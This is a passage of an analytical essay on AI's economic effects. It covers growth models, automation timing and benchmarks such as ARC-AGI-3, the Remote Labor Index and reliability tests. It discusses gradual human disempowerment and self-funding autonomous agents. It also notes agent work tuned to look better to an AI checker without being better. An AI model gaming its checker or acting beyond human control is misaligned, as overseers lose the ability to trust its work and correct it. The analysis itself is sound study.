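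Jones and Tonetti extend the idea to the whole economy. Their model includes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is a "weak link": even an unlimited supply of the others leaves output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP grows by a factor of

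(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Making all of it free would raise GDP by about 2% with *σ* at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then consider every job that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they take to account for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of those jobs would raise GDP by 18% with *σ* at 0.3, their preferred value, by 50% at 0.5 and by 238% at 0.75.

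An 18% gain from unlimited free office work sounds implausibly small. It is that small partly because the calculation assumes nothing else changes, so the freed office workers don't retrain as electricians or nurses, even though those jobs now limit output. *GATE* (2025), another growth model, includes such moves, and the tasks that machines can't do limit growth more when workers are slow to move into them. The range from 18% to 238% also shows that the result depends heavily on *σ*, and a value from past decades may not apply to a technology that can help with so many different tasks.

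Bottlenecks that slow growth from AI offer less protection against harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before that AI had done much for growth.

### Why automation could come late and then quickly

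In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled production processes in which one bad step ruins the whole product. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the everyday example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps of a recipe.

The O-ring model multiplies the quality of each production step to get the quality of the finished product. If a product takes ten steps and each reaches 90% of perfect quality, the result is 35% as good as it could be. Perfecting one step raises that to 39%. But if the other nine steps are already perfect, the same improvement raises the result from 90% to 100%. So as machines get better at their part of a job, the remaining human part becomes more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a 2015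 passage in which the economist David Autor makes this point.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that a worker's time is limited. When a machine takes over some of her tasks, she can spend longer on the others and do them better, so her pay may rise. Automating one task also changes whether it is worth automating the next. A firm may therefore automate nothing for years while AI improves smoothly, and then automate several tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks a machine could do, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs while automation is partial.

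In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), by Demirer, Horton and colleagues, the order of the tasks has a similar effect. AI can carry out a chain of neighbouring steps, and a person checks only the end result. A job might have five steps that take a worker ten minutes each. The AI's own time is negligible, but someone needs 12 minutes to check each unbroken run of AI steps. If the AI can do only the first, third and fifth steps, automating each one saves ten minutes of work but adds 12 minutes of checking, so the firm automates nothing, even though the AI can do 60% of the job. Once a new version can also do the second and fourth steps, the AI can do all five in one run, and the job takes 12 minutes instead of 50.

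A firm might even give the AI a step that a person does better, simply because it lies between two steps that the AI does well. Demirer and colleagues report that the steps people hand to AI tend to cluster in chains. Errors are more likely in a longer chain, so how long a chain can get in practice depends on the AI's reliability. My numbers don't account for this.

Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* derives a similar pattern from the way people learn. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones. A lawyer who reads the documents herself may argue the case better, so she might keep reading them even when software could do it. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore changes little, but once the rest can be automated too, it becomes worthwhile to hand over all of them. The jump is larger if the machine also learns from its work and can cover a wider range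 of tasks than any one person. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* concludes that governments should strengthen the safety net beforehand, because retraining programmes would be too slow for a sudden change.

These models give good reason not to be reassured by a stable labour market, but they aren't evidence that a sudden change is coming. A workflow with one step that AI never masters could stay mostly human indefinitely, and it would look just like a workflow that is about to be automated. Even if individual jobs change suddenly, they may do so in different years, so the economy as a whole could still change gradually.

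### If machines could do everything

The growth that models predict depends heavily on whether any tasks stay with people for good. Jones and Tonetti compare three cases. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, making the other 95% infinitely productive raises output about 3.6 times when *σ* is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, they also do the research that improves machines, and growth explodes. In the intermediate case, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

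How soon any of this happens depends on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving at the pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being useful at that point. The fast scenario also starts from growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual rate, so its dates are hard to take literally.

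In the slow scenario, all three possibilities look the same in the growth statistics for about 75 years. Until then, no one could tell from those statistics whether machines would eventually take over every task or stop at 97%.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, predicts much faster change, with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its author expects machines to take over tasks earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and disagrees with him about how far growth will be constrained.

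*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models one reason why automation might lead to more automation. Data improve machines on the tasks they already do and let them take over new ones, much as customer feedback helps AI developers train their agents. Under some conditions, machines eventually do every task, but the last ones take a very long time to automate. Labour's share of tasks falls according to a power law. For example, it might halve from 10% to 5% in ten years, then take 20 years to halve again and another 40 to halve after that. When firms also reinvest in more capital, growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate in the long run.

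Restrepo has modelled an economy in which computers can do nearly all valuable work. In Windfall Trust's summary of the result, output grows with computing power, and wages fall towards the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If computers can do a job for $4 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person $30 an hour to do it. People could still be well off, but they would need income from something other than their work.

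### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen to people's influence if nobody needed their labour. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI tried to take it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together.

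Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions can't run without them. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and what they wanted would have less effect on what the economy produced.

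Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and can be less responsive to their citizens. Taxes on AI companies might have the same effect everywhere. Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If machines could sustain such an ideology, that safeguard would no longer apply.

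Competition would push everyone in this direction, much as Gwern expects it to push firms to drop human approvals. Countries would face the same pressure from rivals. Young people would also stop training for careers they expected machines to take, which would make the machines harder to do without. Institutions also can't easily fix one another's problems. If the government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes.

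Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes that could occur even if each AI system did what it was told. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could always outbid them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, objects that someone would still be giving the orders. If AI systems obey their owners, it is hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could lose control of them. On this view, a few people would become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not be disempowered. The objection seems right about the early stages, and the outcome would be bad for most people either way. It is less convincing about later stages, when owners may be approving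 plans they can't understand and competition could stop them from slowing down.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the argument leaves out resistance. The feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe always makes things worse, but real societies also have strikes, political movements and bans. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Beliefs also matter, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause a major upheaval before the AI arrives.

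Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies to spend their growing wealth on lobbying and governments to use AI to stop protests before they spread. Jedlička is right that they give people little chance of winning, and timing could make a big difference. Workers have the most bargaining power while the economy still needs them, but they may not feel any urgency then. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, which fits the O-ring argument that the remaining human tasks become more valuable. If the last tasks in many jobs were automated quickly, people would have little time between noticing the problem and losing the means to act.

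The weak-link models suggest an even more basic objection. In Jones and Tonetti's version where people must always do a small part of the work, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero. Machines become so abundant that nearly all the income goes to the people who do what machines can't, so workers would have plenty of economic influence. The economic part of the disempowerment argument therefore depends on machines taking over practically all work before anyone stops them.

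### Which results need generality, autonomy or independence

The elasticity example, the aggregate rule and the bottleneck bound apply to any machine that does some task more cheaply, including a spreadsheet. The models of chained tasks require some autonomy, because the savings come from letting AI complete several steps before a person checks the work. Trammell's largest jump also requires generality, because the machines must learn on the job and cover more tasks than any one person could.

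Full automation is harder to classify. The growth models measure automation by task rather than by system, so thousands of narrow machines would have the same effect as one general machine. In practice, the last tasks to be automated would probably be the unpredictable ones. Jones and Tonetti mention comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. It is hard to imagine a separate narrow machine for every surprise in such work, so an economy without human labour would be fairly good evidence that machines had become general. Gradual disempowerment requires the same breadth, as well as enough autonomy for machines to make most of the important decisions.

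None of these results depends on machines being independent. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might one day effectively own themselves, which would give them resources without a human sponsor, but their argument works just as well if every machine has an owner and follows that owner's instructions.

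## Tests on hard problems and on whole paid projects

The economic models treat the range of tasks that machines can do as an input. Tests are meant to measure that range, but how capable machines appear depends heavily on which tasks the tests include. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems and as much as 99.9% on unfamiliar puzzle games, but 20.8% on a set of freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company.

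### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's test of unfamiliar puzzles, consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal. They have to work out both by trying actions and watching what changes, then plan how to win. People can solve every game in the set.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as on finishing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so a program that tries every possible move scores badly. The baseline leaves out players who didn't finish, which makes the standard higher than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%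 on the public games.

In its most detailed comparison with people, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes give some idea of how it used so few actions. It developed a shorthand for where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. When testers also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved.

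This is fairly strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules, an important part of generality, but weaker evidence of breadth, since every task is a grid game.

### Why the harness matters so much

In July 2026, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's staff reviewed the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

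OpenAI made two changes. It kept the reasoning, and it replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting the start of it. With no change to the model itself, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter at a cost of about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness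 at maximum effort.

Many news reports, including one by TNW, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists them side by side, with a footnote about the settings. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

It isn't clear which harness is the better test. A model on the standard harness is a bit like a player who forgets everything after each move except their notes. Human testers didn't have this handicap, so the provider's harness is arguably the fairer comparison with people. It is also closer to the product that customers buy. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Knowing what to write down is useful because any long job eventually produces more material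 than can fit in a model's context.

The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness in November 2026 and 97.7% with its provider's harness. The gap between the two harnesses was 37 points for Astra and is 19 for the newer Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change but declined to call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules, a definite end and a narrow format, whereas much of what people learn to do has none of these. ARC Prize had already given its warning about perfect scores when it launched the test, so it does not seem to have raised its standard in response to Astra's result.

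### Mathematics with known answers

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest problems, Tier 4, are at the level of mathematical research. Unlike a player of ARC-AGI-3, the system is given an exact goal. The problems are hard because of the reasoning and the amount of specialised mathematics they require.

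OpenAI reports scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for Sol. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Astra's score is from the corrected version of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so small differences between scores on the original version were not very informative.

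A problem with a known answer also differs from research, where nobody can be sure an answer exists. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240. OpenAI says that Astra helped to lower it to 186. A result like that is better evidence of mathematical ability than any test score, at least once other mathematicians have checked the proof. But mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, and there is no such check for whether a client will like an animated advertisement.

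### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a test to measure how often an AI agent could finish a job that somebody had paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it.

The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They also obtained some projects from people outside Upwork. After several rounds of review, 240 projects remained, in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Clients had originally paid $633 per project on average, though half the projects cost $200 or less. A typical project had taken the professional 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raised the average to about 29.

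Each project consists of a brief describing the job, the files needed to do it, and the work the professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files, works without further guidance, and hands in its own version.

Trained human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job and, if so, whether it is as good as the professional's or better. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, so judges now assess the work as a whole.

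Judges reportedly agreed more than 94% of the time. This offers limited reassurance when only 2.5% of projects pass, because two judges who each passed that share at random would agree on about 95% of them. Agreement will be a much more useful check now that leading agents pass a substantial share of the projects.

The selection also favours jobs an agent can do alone. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that required talking to the client, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out some work that judges couldn't easily inspect in a browser, including back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. An automation rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 40% of remote work.

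### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Some reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a figure the Center itself had published in AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the Center had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The early figure fits 35 successes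 out of 218, and 15.8% fits 38 out of 240, so the Center probably tested Fable 5 on the missing projects later and found that it passed three.

The record has since more than doubled. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, gives the leaderboard of 10 November. Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, Astra with 20.8%, Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%. Opus 5.5 and Astra are only one project apart, so their order means very little, but Fable 5.2's lead of about 48 projects is meaningful.

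The Center says the best score has been doubling every three months, and the figures support this. It adds that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen replies that this is a forecast rather than a measurement, and that a percentage can't double again once it passes 50%.

A sharp rise in the automation rate may also come from a modest improvement in the agents. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, the agent has the same chance of meeting each one, and the client rejects the work if it misses any. An agent with an 83% chance of meeting each requirement would pass about 2.5% of projects, while one with a 96% chance would pass about 44%. This is the O-ring model again, and it would explain why scores stayed near zero for so long and then rose sharply. The numbers are only illustrative, because real clients forgive some faults and not others.

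### Better models or better equipment

Part of the rise comes from changes to the test set-up. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one.

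The Center also added what it calls a worker-critic loop. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent reviews it as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

More time and software don't seem to explain most of the gain. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even though it already had a longer time limit and more software. The July models all had the improved set-up, yet Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also had three times the budget, which makes that comparison less clean, but its higher price per word meant it couldn't do three times the work. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably also reflects a better model, but thezvi notes that Fable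 5.2 is considerably cheaper and faster, so it could do more revisions on a fixed budget.

The budget also affects whether using the agent would save a client money. Suppose the client always pays for an agent's attempt first and hires a freelancer if it fails. With a success rate *p*, an attempt costing *c* pays off on average only when the freelancer's price is above

*c* / *p*

If Fable 5 succeeds 15.8% of the time and uses its full $150 budget, a project's price would have to exceed about $950 for the client to save money, which is well above the average project price. At a 41.3% success rate with the same budget, the threshold falls to about $360. Neither figure includes the time the client spends checking the agent's work. Both also assume that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. If they succeed mostly on the cheaper ones, the saving would be much smaller,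 because the cheaper half of the projects accounts for at most about a sixth of the total value.

Separately, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for real freelancers is already shifting.

### When machines judge the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built an agent that inspected both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted how strict the agent was until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, matching the human verdicts. It then used the same agent to judge two newer models.

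| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated the newer models' performance by a factor of two to three, although it mostly ranked the models correctly. The Center attributes this to the judge needing the same skill with professional software that agents lack. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the problem, but a judge that struggles with 3D software may look only at the picture.

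The worker-critic loop may have made this worse. If an agent revises its work until an AI critic approves it, an AI judge should also rate it highly, whether or not a client would like it. This would help explain why a judge that worked on older models failed on newer ones, but the Center doesn't test it.

Companies that use one AI system to check another's work could easily have the same problem. Some of the apparent improvement in quality might come from work that looks better to the checker without being better. Because of this problem, only the human judges' scores on the Remote Labor Index are worth quoting.

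### Long projects were not harder

Mazeika and colleagues had recorded how long each project took the professional, so the Center could check whether agents did worse on longer ones. Success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This is a problem for time horizons, which describe a model's ability by the length of task it can complete and seem to work reasonably well for programming.

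The Center suggests that many things besides length make a project hard for AI. A trained musician can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, but models still fail at it. Yet a model may take minutes to produce an illustration that would take a person hours. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents now do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and organising data. They do worst when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

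There were so few successes across projects of different lengths that a moderate decline in the success rate on longer projects could have gone unnoticed in July. Still, the result is a good reason not to read the average of 29 hours as a measure of how long agents can work alone. The average is how long the job takes a person, and an agent may have finished in a small fraction of that time.

### Office work in GDPval and APEX-Agents

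Two other tests cover work closer to an ordinary office job. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer quote that meets World Health Organization standards. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. A typical task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law.

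Brand and Burnham compared all three tests in February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Source | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them |
| Main output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Mostly short text answers | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
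| Judge | People, against a professional's work | AI, against a list of facts | People, against a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The 74% on GDPval and the automation rate both include ties. The large gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index at the time probably had more to do with the kind of output than with the length of the job, since models were much better at text than at images and 3D design. Using an AI judge is less of a worry on APEX-Agents because it only has to check for particular facts.

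GDPval scores from different sources aren't always comparable. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI model compares the answers. thezvi reports that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, even though Fable 5.2 passes almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so both results could be right, but the use of an AI judge might also explain the difference.

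Scores also depend on how a test gives credit. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Fable 5.2 scores 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict scoring. A manager who has to find and complete the missing part of a task would care more about the lower number.

### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on these tests improve. But they argue that even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could take over a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It never has to ask what the client meant, deal with a change of plan or know that the finance department rejects a certain kind of invoice. APEX-Agents does include irrelevant and duplicate files, but the test's designers put them there deliberately.

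The professional who did each job in the Remote Labor Index supplied its brief, and reviewers followed up if anything was missing. This is an extra advantage, because finding out what the client wants can be a large part of a real project, and here a person has already done it.

Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. This seems right for most office jobs, but freelancing is different because many projects arrive as a short brief and a few files. Firms can also reorganise work to suit AI. If a manager can divide a job into 20 clear assignments, agents may do most of it without understanding the whole, much as Drexler's separate services would. The people who write the assignments would then matter more, though there might be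 far fewer of them.

Epoch also tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, but none met its standard for an employee. One research organisation is a very small sample of the economy, but the result fits the argument that a model can excel at prepared problems and still fall short in an actual job.

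### Autonomy, independence and paying the bills

A very high score on the Remote Labor Index would be good evidence of autonomy within a single assignment, because the agent would be turning a brief into finished professional work, sometimes over many hours, with no person correcting it. The score would also be evidence of generality, because the same system would be handling jewellery, floor plans and sound. A single pass through the projects wouldn't establish reliability, though.

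Each game in ARC-AGI-3 already has a goal, which the player has to discover. The benchmark therefore doesn't test for independence, even though ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it measures. A system that is excellent at discovering these goals can work out what somebody else wants from very few clues, which would make it a better tool.

The index can also help estimate whether an AI agent could support itself financially. An agent that sold its work would have the same break-even price as a client who tries AI first. If it spent $150 per attempt and succeeded 15.8% of the time, it would earn about $100 per attempt at the average project price, losing about $50. With a 41.3% success rate, it would earn about $260 and make about $110 in profit. On these rough figures, the best agents may recently have become able to pay for their own computing by freelancing.

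AI agents would first need clients, an account on a platform, permission to keep the fees and some reason to earn money for themselves. Competition from other agents would soon push prices down. In all of these tests, people choose the assignment and pay for the computer, so even a perfect score would not show whether a system would ever look for work that nobody had given it.

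## Reliability over repeated attempts and long tasks

An agent that passes 90% of its test projects may still need a person to check every project. The pass rate doesn't show whether the same projects fail each time, whether anyone could have predicted the failures, or how much a failure costs. A firm needs to know these things before it lets an agent work unsupervised.

### How errors compound

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong before anybody sees the result. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *q*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the job. It then completes a job of *n* steps with probability

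*q*^*n*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of 100-step jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. A short test would barely show the difference, because the first agent would pass a five-step task about 95% of the time and the second about 99.5%.

The formula stops working once the agent can repair its own mistakes, as a coding agent does when a test fails. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step does no more harm than a rate of 0.1%, and the agent again finishes about 90% of the jobs. But the agent has to notice the mistake and be able to undo it, and it may be able to do neither if it pays the wrong supplier. Misunderstanding the brief is just as bad, since the agent can carry out every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing.

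Real mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads one table will probably misread the next ten, so its errors are concentrated in a few jobs. It therefore finishes more jobs without a mistake than the formula predicts from the same error rate.

AI agents can succeed repeatedly at some very long tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, although the median run took about 15 hours. Hacking suits an agent that recovers well from mistakes, because the agent can tell when an attack on one machine has failed, and the failure usually sets it back only slightly.

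Irreversible mistakes would matter most for a machine without a human sponsor. A firm can refill its agent's account or restore its access after a mistake. An independent agent that lost its money or computing power might be unable to recover. If it had a 1% chance of making such a mistake each day, it would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Narayanan's group at Princeton, is the most systematic attempt to measure reliability. It takes its definition of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators want to know how a system fails as well as how often. It uses twelve metrics to measure the four parts of reliability that Narayanan lists.

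| Dimension | What the metrics cover | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives small changes | Injected tool faults, changed data formats and reworded the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
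| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Had a language model review the agent's work |

Their measure of consistent results shows why accuracy isn't enough. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

This measure equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Narayanan's two agents both have 70% accuracy, but the dependable one scores 1 and the unpredictable one 0.16.

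The team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the remaining 26.

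Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan's keynote for AI as Normal Technology. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, which is more open-ended.

Most of the agents tested still performed well when a tool timed out or a database returned its columns in a different order, but many did worse when somebody reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run.

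Agents did become better at estimating their overall chance of success, but that alone doesn't help users decide which results to check. An agent that claims 80% confidence in everything and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. To help users decide what to check, its confidence must be higher on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Recent models had generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

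The slow rise in reliability partly reflects how the team measured it. An agent that fails every time scores as perfectly consistent. If its success rate on a task then rises from zero to a half, its accuracy goes up and its consistency falls to zero. Some of the lag is therefore to be expected while models are learning to do new things. The overall score also counts whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order, which a customer who only wants a refund would not notice. Agents still seem to have become much more capable without becoming nearly as dependable, but comparing a gain of five or ten points in reliability with a steep rise in capability probably exaggerates the difference. The study's newest models also predate GPT-6 Astra.

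### Which tasks fail

Newer tests that repeat each task show where the failures are. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has 100 everyday tasks built from more than ten million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. The agent has to work through a realistic mess of emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages. The median task has 188 files, and some of the files are out of date.

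The researchers ran twelve models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each time, totaling 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, passing 62.5% of single attempts. Its results over three attempts were very different from what we would expect if it had an independent 62.5% chance of passing every task.

| GPT-6 Astra over three attempts | Predicted from equal chances | Actual result |
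|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 94.7% | 75.1% |
| Three successes | 24.4% | 48.8% |

Astra passed all three attempts on about half the tasks, failed all three on about a quarter, and had mixed results on the rest. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. This makes it much closer to an agent that reliably completes 70% of tasks, which is useful, than to one that has a 70% chance of completing any given task, which is not.

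Three attempts is still a small number. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time would pass it three times in a row 73% of the time. *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark of business workflows, repeats each task 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that Astra passed 58.3% of single attempts. Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed 147 on every one. If its chance of passing had been 58.3% on every task, its odds of passing any given task 20 times in a row would have been about one in 50,000.

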